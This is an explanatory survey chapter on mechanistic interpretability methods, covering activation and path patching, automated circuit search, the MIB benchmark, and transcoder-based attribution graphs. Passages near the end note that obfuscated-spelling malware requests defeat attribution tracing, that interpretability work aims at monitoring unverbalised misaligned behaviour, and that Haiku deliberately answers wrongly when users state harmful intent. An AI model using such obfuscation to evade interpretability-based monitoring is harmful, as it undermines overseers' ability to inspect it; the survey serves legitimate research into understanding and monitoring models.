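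Activation patching can give different results for the same model depending on whether the prompt is corrupted with noise or replaced with a counterfactual prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while replacing the landmark produced a peak that barely stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

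Part of the gap may come from what each method removes. A prompt about the Colosseum still refers to a famous European landmark, while noise can hide even that information. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the gap also arises because noise disrupts the network's normal workings. Their evidence comes from a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads in late layers, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

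On normal prompts, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes an equally normal sentence whose answer is "John", and the heads worked as before with the names switched. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored four other heads that normally steer the name movers. This brought the gap between the two names' logits back to 1.04 after the name change but only to 0.49 after the noise, where 1 is full recovery.

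They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, counterfactual prompts gave the sharper peak. Still, they recommend counterfactual prompts wherever a suitable replacement exists, because the model would produce the resulting activations in normal use.

Patching a window of layers can also exaggerate a peak. With noise and ten-layer windows, as in the 2022 procedure, the highest effect was 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Such a map shows the combined effect of the layers in each window. The choice of score also affects which heads patching detects. In the name task, two heads lower the right name's logit. After the name change, the right name has an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than that, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two heads when they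 measured probabilities. They found both when they measured the difference between the names' logits.

### Path patching

Changing an attention head's output affects every component that receives it. Ordinary patching therefore can't distinguish a head that affects the model's output directly from one that acts through another head. Path patching changes what a chosen component receives from the head and leaves the other routes unchanged.

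Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the name task backwards from the logits. They replaced each head's output, on its direct route to the logits only, with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. Replacing the output of three heads caused a large drop, and these were the name movers. They next looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, and found four. These heads attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name. They depend on other heads that detect that "John" has already appeared. The full circuit has 26 heads, which together find the names, drop the repeated one, and output the one that remains.

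Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to a running sum. Writing the input separately for each of the four paths gives

$$Y = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

With $f_0(x) = 2x$, $f_1(a) = a^2$ and an input of 1, the output is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. To test the path through both layers, we set only $x_3$ to its counterfactual value, here 0, and the output falls to 4. To test the direct path from $f_0$ to the output, we set only $x_1$ to 0, and the output falls to 10. Patching $f_0$ as a whole lowers the output to 2 but doesn't show that most of the effect passes through $f_1$.

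A hypothesis is a list of paths that matter. The program gives every other path a counterfactual input and measures the average error. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues divide this error by the average effect of replacing the whole input, and subtract the result from 1 to get the proportion explained.

This test has been applied to induction heads, which continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan". In the standard account, a first-layer head labels each token with the one before it, and a second-layer head uses the label to find what followed the earlier "N". This account describes a real mechanism, but its paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the predictions in a two-layer model without MLPs. Adding paths through other first-layer heads that process the same tokens raised the figure to 48.6%.

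### Automated search

Wang and colleagues chose each step of their search by hand. ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), automates the patching. It starts at the output and overwrites one incoming connection (an edge) at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt. If the output barely changes, ACDC removes the edge. It then moves to the components at the other end of the remaining edges and repeats the test.

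This takes at least one run per edge. Attribution patching, also from 2023, estimates every effect from one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass. If $a$ is an activation in the clean run and $a'$ its corrupted value, the estimate is

$$\Delta F \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes edge attribution patching, which extends attribution patching to the connections between components. The method multiplies the change in the sender's output by the slope at the receiver's input, so the same set of slopes can be used for every connection.

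The estimate fails where gradient times input fails, such as at the saturated unit from the previous section. In 2024, researchers combined edge attribution with integrated gradients, taking the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted values.

These methods use many pairs of prompts to find a circuit for a task, whereas attribution graphs, the subject of the next section, describe the model's computation on a single prompt.

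### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared search methods on four tasks: the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from a set called ARC. They used four models, from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B. To score a circuit $C$, they overwrite everything outside it with activations from a counterfactual prompt and measure $m$, the gap between the logits of the original and counterfactual answers. Its faithfulness is

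$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the program has overwritten everything. If the gap is 4 for the full model, −2 with everything overwritten and 2.5 for the circuit, then $f$ is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve of $f$ and the line at 1, so 0 is best. It penalises circuits that do better than the model as well as those that do worse. A circuit can do better if it leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely. A companion metric, the area under $f$, rewards circuits that do better than the model.

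| Circuit-model distance (lower is better) | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama 3.1 8B | Colours, Llama 3.1 8B | ARC (hard), Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients, between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
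| With integrated gradients, between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Whole components, with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

Edge attribution with integrated gradients between inputs did best on average, although plain edge attribution beat it in two of these five columns. Information Flow Routes, which doesn't intervene on the model, did worse than random edges in two columns.

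Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than its own approximation on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is so slow. They also point out that it measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change at once. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the name task and checked how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, integrated gradients between activations reached 0.81, randomly assigned scores reached 0.44 and exact patching reached 0.28.

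The distance is a poor measure of how well a method finds small circuits, because it weights every percentage of edges equally. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness with up to 5% of the edges and full faithfulness from 10% onwards would still score about 0.07. Faithfulness at one small size is more informative for someone who wants a circuit small enough to read.

MIB also has a track for finding the activations that represent a particular concept. One hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. To test this, the program copies the supposed "carry" activation from "30+47=", where there is no carry, into "17+25=". If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best method achieved this in 65% of cases for Llama, using directions learned from examples of the hypothesised variable. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn a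 dictionary of directions without such examples, did no better than single neurons.

Entries to a shared task built on MIB later improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective steps were combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions.

### Patching several components at once

*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for sets of components, because the effects of separate patches aren't additive. In GPT-2 small, patching two heads together can change the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

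Yan and colleagues mostly studied gender bias. After "The technician told the customer that she", a biased model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical ending "could pay with cash" than to the anti-stereotypical "had completed the repair", because it resolves "she" to the customer. The counterfactual prompt replaces "she" with "he". They divide the probability of the anti-stereotypical ending by that of the stereotypical one, and their metric $\ell$ is the relative increase in this ratio after patching. The task is to find a set of at most $S$ components that makes $\ell$ as large as possible when patched.

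GPT-2 small's 144 heads have far too many subsets to try, so the algorithm, PGB-CT, lets each component be partly patched. A number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 mixes the component's own output with its counterfactual value. Gradient descent then minimises

$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

The first term rewards a large effect, the second penalises using many components, and the third pushes every $m_i$ towards 0 or 1. Both penalties grow during the search, which stops when at most $S$ components have $m_i > 0.5$.

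The main comparisons were with a top-k search, which tests components separately and takes the strongest, and a greedy search, which adds the best component at each step. On GPT-2 medium, with 10% of the heads and the WinoGender dataset, PGB-CT reached an $\ell$ of 0.203 in 1.6 minutes, compared with 0.191 in 2.8 minutes for top-k and 0.208 in 357 minutes for greedy. On the larger GPT-2 XL, with 40% of the heads, PGB-CT reached 0.212 in 3.5 minutes and top-k reached 0.188 in 29 minutes. Top-k scored higher than PGB-CT in one comparison, on Llama 3.2 1B with 10% of the heads, by 0.450 to 0.366.

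PGB-CT thus comes close to greedy search with a small fraction of the computation. Unlike ACDC, it finds the components that can change a metric most when patched together, and these may not reproduce the model's behaviour on their own. Partial patching also mixes activations in ways that the model may never produce itself. In a test of how the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA tracks variables, the method with $S = 10$ found a compact set of eight heads and two MLP blocks.

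### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues set three conditions for a circuit, which later papers have adopted or adapted. Let $F$ be the average target score, here the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $C \setminus K$ the circuit without a set of components $K$. Removing a component means replacing its activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names.

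- A circuit is faithful if it performs like the model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- It is complete if it still performs like the model after the same components are missing from both. For every $K \subseteq C$, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small.
- It is minimal if every component $v$ matters in some situation. For each $v$ there should be a $K$ such that removing $v$ from $C \setminus K$ changes $F$ substantially.

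The circuit was fairly faithful, reaching 87% of the model's score of 3.56. Every component passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1% of the model's score. The circuit did worse on completeness. Random choices of $K$ revealed no large gaps, but a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole score.

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, use simpler tests on a transformer that writes equations to fit data. For them, a circuit is complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour, and minimal if removing any one of its components from the circuit causes a clear drop. These tests are easier to run, but no circuit can pass all of them when a behaviour has a perfect backup. Suppose two separate circuits can each do the job alone. Destroying the behaviour requires removing components from both,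 yet a circuit that contains one whole mechanism still works after losing a component of the other, so it isn't minimal. The definitions from Wang and colleagues avoid this, because they allow the second mechanism to be removed before testing a component of the first.

### How far circuits depend on the test

The circuit found depends on the ablation method. Using the same search and accuracy criterion, van Breda and Acar found a circuit of 50 components for the logarithm when they patched with averages and one of 84 when they patched with values from altered inputs. In MIB, edge attribution on GPT-2 small had a distance of 0.29 with averages and 0.03 with counterfactual activations. However, MIB also evaluates circuits with counterfactual activations, which favours the counterfactual version in this comparison.

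Mueller and colleagues reply that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If the replacement is a random name, the task is to prefer the right name to a random one, which may need a different circuit. Zhang and Nanda's results support this. Patching found at most one of the three name movers when they altered the second "John", but nearly every variant found all three when they altered the first two names instead. The name movers were present in both cases, so whether patching could find them depended on the comparison. This argument supports treating circuits as answers to specific questions, but it doesn't justify ablations that push a model into states it never normally reaches.

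**Self-repair.** Ablation can also make an important component look almost irrelevant, because other components can compensate for its absence. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the gap between the names' logits fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suspect dropout is the cause, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

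Heimersheim and Nanda answer that compensation is usually incomplete. They cite a study of this "Hydra effect" in which backups replaced about 70% of a lost contribution, leaving an effect large enough to detect. The 5% drop in the name task suggests that the remaining effect isn't always large enough to rely on. Path patching helps more, since it identified the name movers by their direct effect on the logits while they were still working, then found the backups after the name movers were removed. Whether the backups belong in the circuit depends on what the circuit is meant to explain or control. They contribute little to explaining a normal run, but anyone who wants to switch the behaviour off has to account for them.

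Patching can support more than one account of the same behavior. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right name. Its score differed from the model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for their full circuit, so the simpler circuit is better on faithfulness alone. Different searches can also find different sets of components that perform almost equally well. In GPT-2 small, with 20% of the heads, PGB-CT and the greedy search scored 0.115 and 0.116 on the gender-bias metric, but of all the heads chosen by either method, only 64% were chosen by both.

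Testing for completeness only partly settles such cases. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the worst-case search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Checking every subset is also impractical, because 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. A circuit that passes these tests is one adequate account of the behaviour, and there may be others.

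**The choice of prompts.** *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits for the name task on variants of the prompts used to find them. Each circuit contained 5% of GPT-2's edges. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on sentences of that kind and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on sentences with filler text had a faithfulness of 0.33 on the ordinary sentences, higher than the circuit found on them. All these values are far below 1, so the results may reflect the weakness of these circuits more than how well good circuits transfer.

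Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept this dependence and include the dataset in the claim, so a circuit explains a behaviour only on the stated prompts, and any broader claim needs its own test. MIB's private test set therefore uses names and objects that don't appear in its public data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

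Researchers can also use a circuit to predict failures on prompts outside the original sample. The circuit in GPT-2 small works by detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues expected it to fail if both names were repeated. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they repeated "John" once more instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. They also saw the heads that normally attend to the repeated "John" attend to the second "Mary" as well, a behavior their original analysis hadn't covered.

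## Attribution graphs: a map from input tokens to output tokens

The circuits in the previous section mostly consist of attention heads and MLP layers. A single MLP layer takes part in nearly everything a model does, so finding that one matters for "Seattle" doesn't show what it contributes. Attribution graphs use much smaller units, internal features that a person can often name, such as one that responds to Texas. Each graph covers one prompt and links its input tokens to the output through these features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, sets out the method, and a companion paper applies it to the Dallas prompt.

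### Imitating the MLP layers

Individual neurons make poor units for tracing because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons must spread each concept over many of them. Sparse autoencoders address this by learning a larger set of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. But *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that such a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. This makes it hard to calculate how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it.

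A transcoder avoids the problem by learning to produce the same output as the MLP from the same input, using features that are mostly inactive. The tracing method can then follow these features instead of the neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each feature $f$ has an encoder vector $e_f$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector $d_f^{\,l}$ for each layer $l$ that it adds to. With $x$ for the residual stream at the feature's own layer, its activation and the imitation of the MLP output are

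$$a_f = \text{JumpReLU}(e_f \cdot x), \qquad \hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{f \text{ at or before layer } l} a_f\, d_f^{\,l}$$

JumpReLU returns its input if the input is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\,l}$ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for active features.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Almost all features are therefore inactive on any given token, but the reconstruction errors are substantial.

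### A replacement model for one prompt

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The best replacement model had the same top prediction as the original 18-layer model on 50% of a test set of moderately difficult tokens, which the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in early layers lead to larger errors in later layers.

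To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output at every layer and position, and add these differences back as constants. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at their values from this run. The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models would respond in the same way to a change.

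With these quantities fixed, the only nonlinearity left is the one inside each feature. Everything that passes between features is linear, so the contribution of one feature to another is a single well-defined number. The graph has four kinds of node: the input tokens' embeddings, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times an effective weight:

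$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The effective weight covers every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. Suppose a Texas feature at the position of "Dallas" has an activation of 4. With an attention weight of 1, a head at the final word "is" would raise the logit of "Austin" by 0.3 per unit of that activation. The head's actual attention weight on "Dallas" is 0.5, so the effective weight is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the edge is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. If the target is a feature, its incoming edges add up to the input to its JumpReLU, so they fully account for its activity on this prompt.

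The program runs one backward pass from each target node, with the nonlinear parts switched off, and reads off the edges from all of that node's sources. The compute required therefore grows with the number of active features. For long prompts, the program can start at the output and expand only the most influential nodes.

### Adding up the paths

"Dallas" can affect "Austin" directly or through any number of features. To compare these routes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their sum. If the absolute values of the edges into "Austin" add up to 1.5, the edge of 0.6 from the Texas feature becomes 0.4. A path's strength is the product of these normalized edges, and a token's influence on an output is the sum of the strengths of all paths between them.

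Take a tiny graph in which "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to the Texas feature, the Texas feature supplies 0.4 of the input to "Austin", and "Dallas" also has a direct edge of 0.1 to "Austin". The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3$$

For a full graph, the sum over all paths is the same matrix series that CAGE uses for generated sentences.

The influence of 0.3 is a share of the computation that leads to "Austin" and doesn't predict how far the logit would fall without "Dallas". It also has no sign. If the direct edge were −0.1, the two routes would partly cancel and the net contribution would be 0.1, but the influence would still be 0.3. Only the signed edges show whether a token raised or lowered the output's logit.

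### Pruning, and two scores for the result

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. It then does the same for the edges, with a threshold of 98%. This typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

A graph of this size is still hard to read, so researchers group features with the same role into supernodes. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the three are grouped into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues did the grouping by hand because no automatic method they tried covered all the cases they needed. Some of this grouping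 is needed because the transcoder often splits a concept into very specific features. For example, the team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than reconstruction errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming edges that don't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

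To calculate both for the tiny graph, suppose that errors supply 0.2 of the input to "Austin" and 0.4 of the input to the Texas feature, and that other tokens supply the rest. Errors then account for 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36 of the influence on "Austin", so the replacement score is 0.64. For completeness, "Austin" has a weight of 1 and an error-free share of 0.8, while the Texas feature has a weight of 0.4 and an error-free share of 0.6:

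$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.4} = 0.74$$

On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Longer paths probably explain the lower replacement score. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps but only 41% after four. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders.

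Shorter paths can also hide real steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders showed seven Copenhagen features in a row, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoders merged them into features in the first layer. The merged path is easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the model actually builds up the signal over several layers.

Pruning lowers completeness because removed nodes count as errors. For another acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting), and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

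### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The Dallas graph for Haiku has six main groups of features. One group responds to "Dallas", one to the idea of a state and one to the idea of a capital. A fourth represents Texas, a fifth promotes the names of capitals, and the sixth promotes "Austin" in particular. To test whether the answer depended on the Texas features, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". We would not expect this answer if Haiku had only memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin".

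In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same structure in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, by tracing ordinary neurons instead of transcoder features. They asked the model the question, and their program found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. Using the neurons' descriptions, they picked 23 that seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into the same six groups.

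They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling any group except the one for "state" changed the top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Changing a single neuron in the group that promotes capitals switched the top answer from the capital to the state (from "Austin" to "Texas", for example) on most of 50 such questions.

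These results are good evidence for an intermediate step through the state. They are weaker evidence of how much each group normally contributes, because the researchers chose a separate factor for each group, and a factor of −4 is far outside the ordinary range. The "state" group also shows that a plausible label and a high attribution score don't guarantee a visible effect.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

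A graph describes the local replacement model, so claims it supports about the original model need separate tests. Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, removed each feature in turn from the original model's run and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72.

Parts of this test are easy to pass. The attention weights stayed fixed during the interventions, as they do in the graph. Direct edges are almost certain to pass because the intervention acts through the same fixed weights that define them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the informative part is whether indirect effects appear. For example, if A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A should also weaken C. In their case studies, they often had to push features to negative values to change the output, and they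 usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the greatest effect.

They also made the same change to both models and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over the following layers.

In Haiku's graph for "36+59=", one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The experiments support the division into separate paths better than they support any precise account of the arithmetic.

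### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph shows what information attention heads moved but not why they moved it, because the method takes the attention weights as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the head attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, which is how an induction head works. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the text after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this omission makes their graphs essentially useless.

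**Reconstruction errors.** Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing backward from the output stops at them. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Haiku refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the text. Transcoders are least accurate on text unlike their training data, which is a serious weakness for security work because an attacker may write such text on purpose.

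**Suppressed features.** By default, the graph contains only active features, but an output can depend on a feature being off. For example, Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question, you may need to explain why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Such comparisons work well if you already suspect which features are missing, but there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

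Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, so a user with a new prompt should expect a useful graph less often than the examples suggest.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed direction, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim used to be to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has put more effort into research likely to help safety work within 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words.

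### Tracing attention

Tracing attention is harder because a head's score for a pair of positions depends on both positions at once. Before the softmax, and leaving out some scaling, position $i$ scores position $j$ by combining the two residual streams with a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$. If we write each stream as a sum of feature activations times feature directions, the score splits into pairs:

$$z_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_f \sum_g a_f\, a_g\, \big(d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g\big)$$

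Here $f$ runs over the features at the query position (the one that attends) and $g$ over those at the key position (the one it may attend to). A positive term raises the attention and a negative one lowers it. With 100 active features on each side, a single head has 10,000 terms for one pair of positions, and the relevant behaviour may be spread over several heads.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used such pairs to explain why Haiku gives wrong answers to people who seem to mean harm. The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer for harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They found that harm-detecting features on the key side combined with refusal features on the query side to reduce attention to the correct option, so the relevant heads failed to pick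 it up.

Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. It is therefore fairly clear that the feature plays a role in withholding answers, though it could also act by routes other than attention. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings at a lab meeting. The question was narrow, and the researchers knew which positions to examine. An attribution graph, by contrast, is supposed to find the relevant parts without a hypothesis.

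### Neurons or learned features

Researchers outside Anthropic can draw these graphs with an open-source library, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). It computes and prunes the graph, displays it in a browser and lets users change features and see how the output changes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* gives Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as the first example models. The library now also supports Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Users can also draw graphs on the Neuronpedia website without installing anything.

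The library works only for models that have transcoders, and training transcoders takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Tracing through the model's own neurons instead requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. Whether transcoders are worth training depends on whether neurons are as hard to interpret as most researchers assumed.

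Ameisen and colleagues included neurons in their comparisons, and both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons. But that comparison selected neurons by how strongly they activated. Arora and colleagues argue that a fair test would run the full tracing method on neurons and select them by their attribution scores.

Their own test used sentences such as "The parents", for which the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". They ranked the units in Llama 3.1 8B by attribution score, kept the highest, and set all the others to their average activations. Two changes made neurons competitive with features from sparse autoencoders. One was to use the neuron activations themselves, $g(xW_{\text{in}})$ in the earlier notation, instead of the MLP's output after the second matrix, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The nonlinearity acts on each activation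 separately, which favors individual neurons taking on distinct roles during training. No similar pressure applies to the individual coordinates of the MLP's output.

The other change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. RelP multiplies a neuron's activation, or the difference between that activation and the one on a counterfactual prompt, by a slope. It computes the slope while holding constant the attention weights, the normalisation and part of the activation function. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost eliminated the preference.

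The comparison used a simple task, subject–verb agreement, and tested neurons against autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders, so it doesn't settle whether neurons would give better attribution graphs than Anthropic's. RelP also treats the attention weights as fixed, so although graphs made of neurons solve the problem of error nodes, they still can't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another.

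A neuron graph is useful only if each neuron's contribution has a clear meaning. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that earlier work focused too much on what makes a neuron fire and too little on what it adds to the output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the token "John" in both.

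To interpret what neurons add, they used the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2026). A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is the right thing to measure for a graph of a single prompt, because a neuron's roles in other contexts don't matter if its role in that prompt is clear. They also found that a neuron's output would mean roughly the same thing in most other layers, which makes neurons along a path easier to compare.

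The third finding is that making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the recall was interpretable, but a graph with a few dozen of them may leave out much of what supports the answer.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, make a stronger case for neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and can study networks directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many small expert networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed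 the rest.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Someone reading a graph has to deal with the number, not the share. In the Qwen model, the limit left 320 expert neurons per token in each layer. Haiku's transcoder has about 235 active features per token, though its reconstruction error means that it also captures less of the computation.

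Neurons may therefore be clear enough to trace individually but too numerous to read. Arora and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Even for the Texas question, they had to choose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, and they call for better ways to group neurons and describe the groups automatically.

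## Using language models to interpret attribution graphs

Computers can now produce attribution graphs much faster than people can interpret them. With four GPUs, Arora and colleagues traced Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 addition problems in about six hours. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a figure of about two hours for an experienced person to interpret one graph. At that rate, interpreting a graph for each of the 10,000 problems would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

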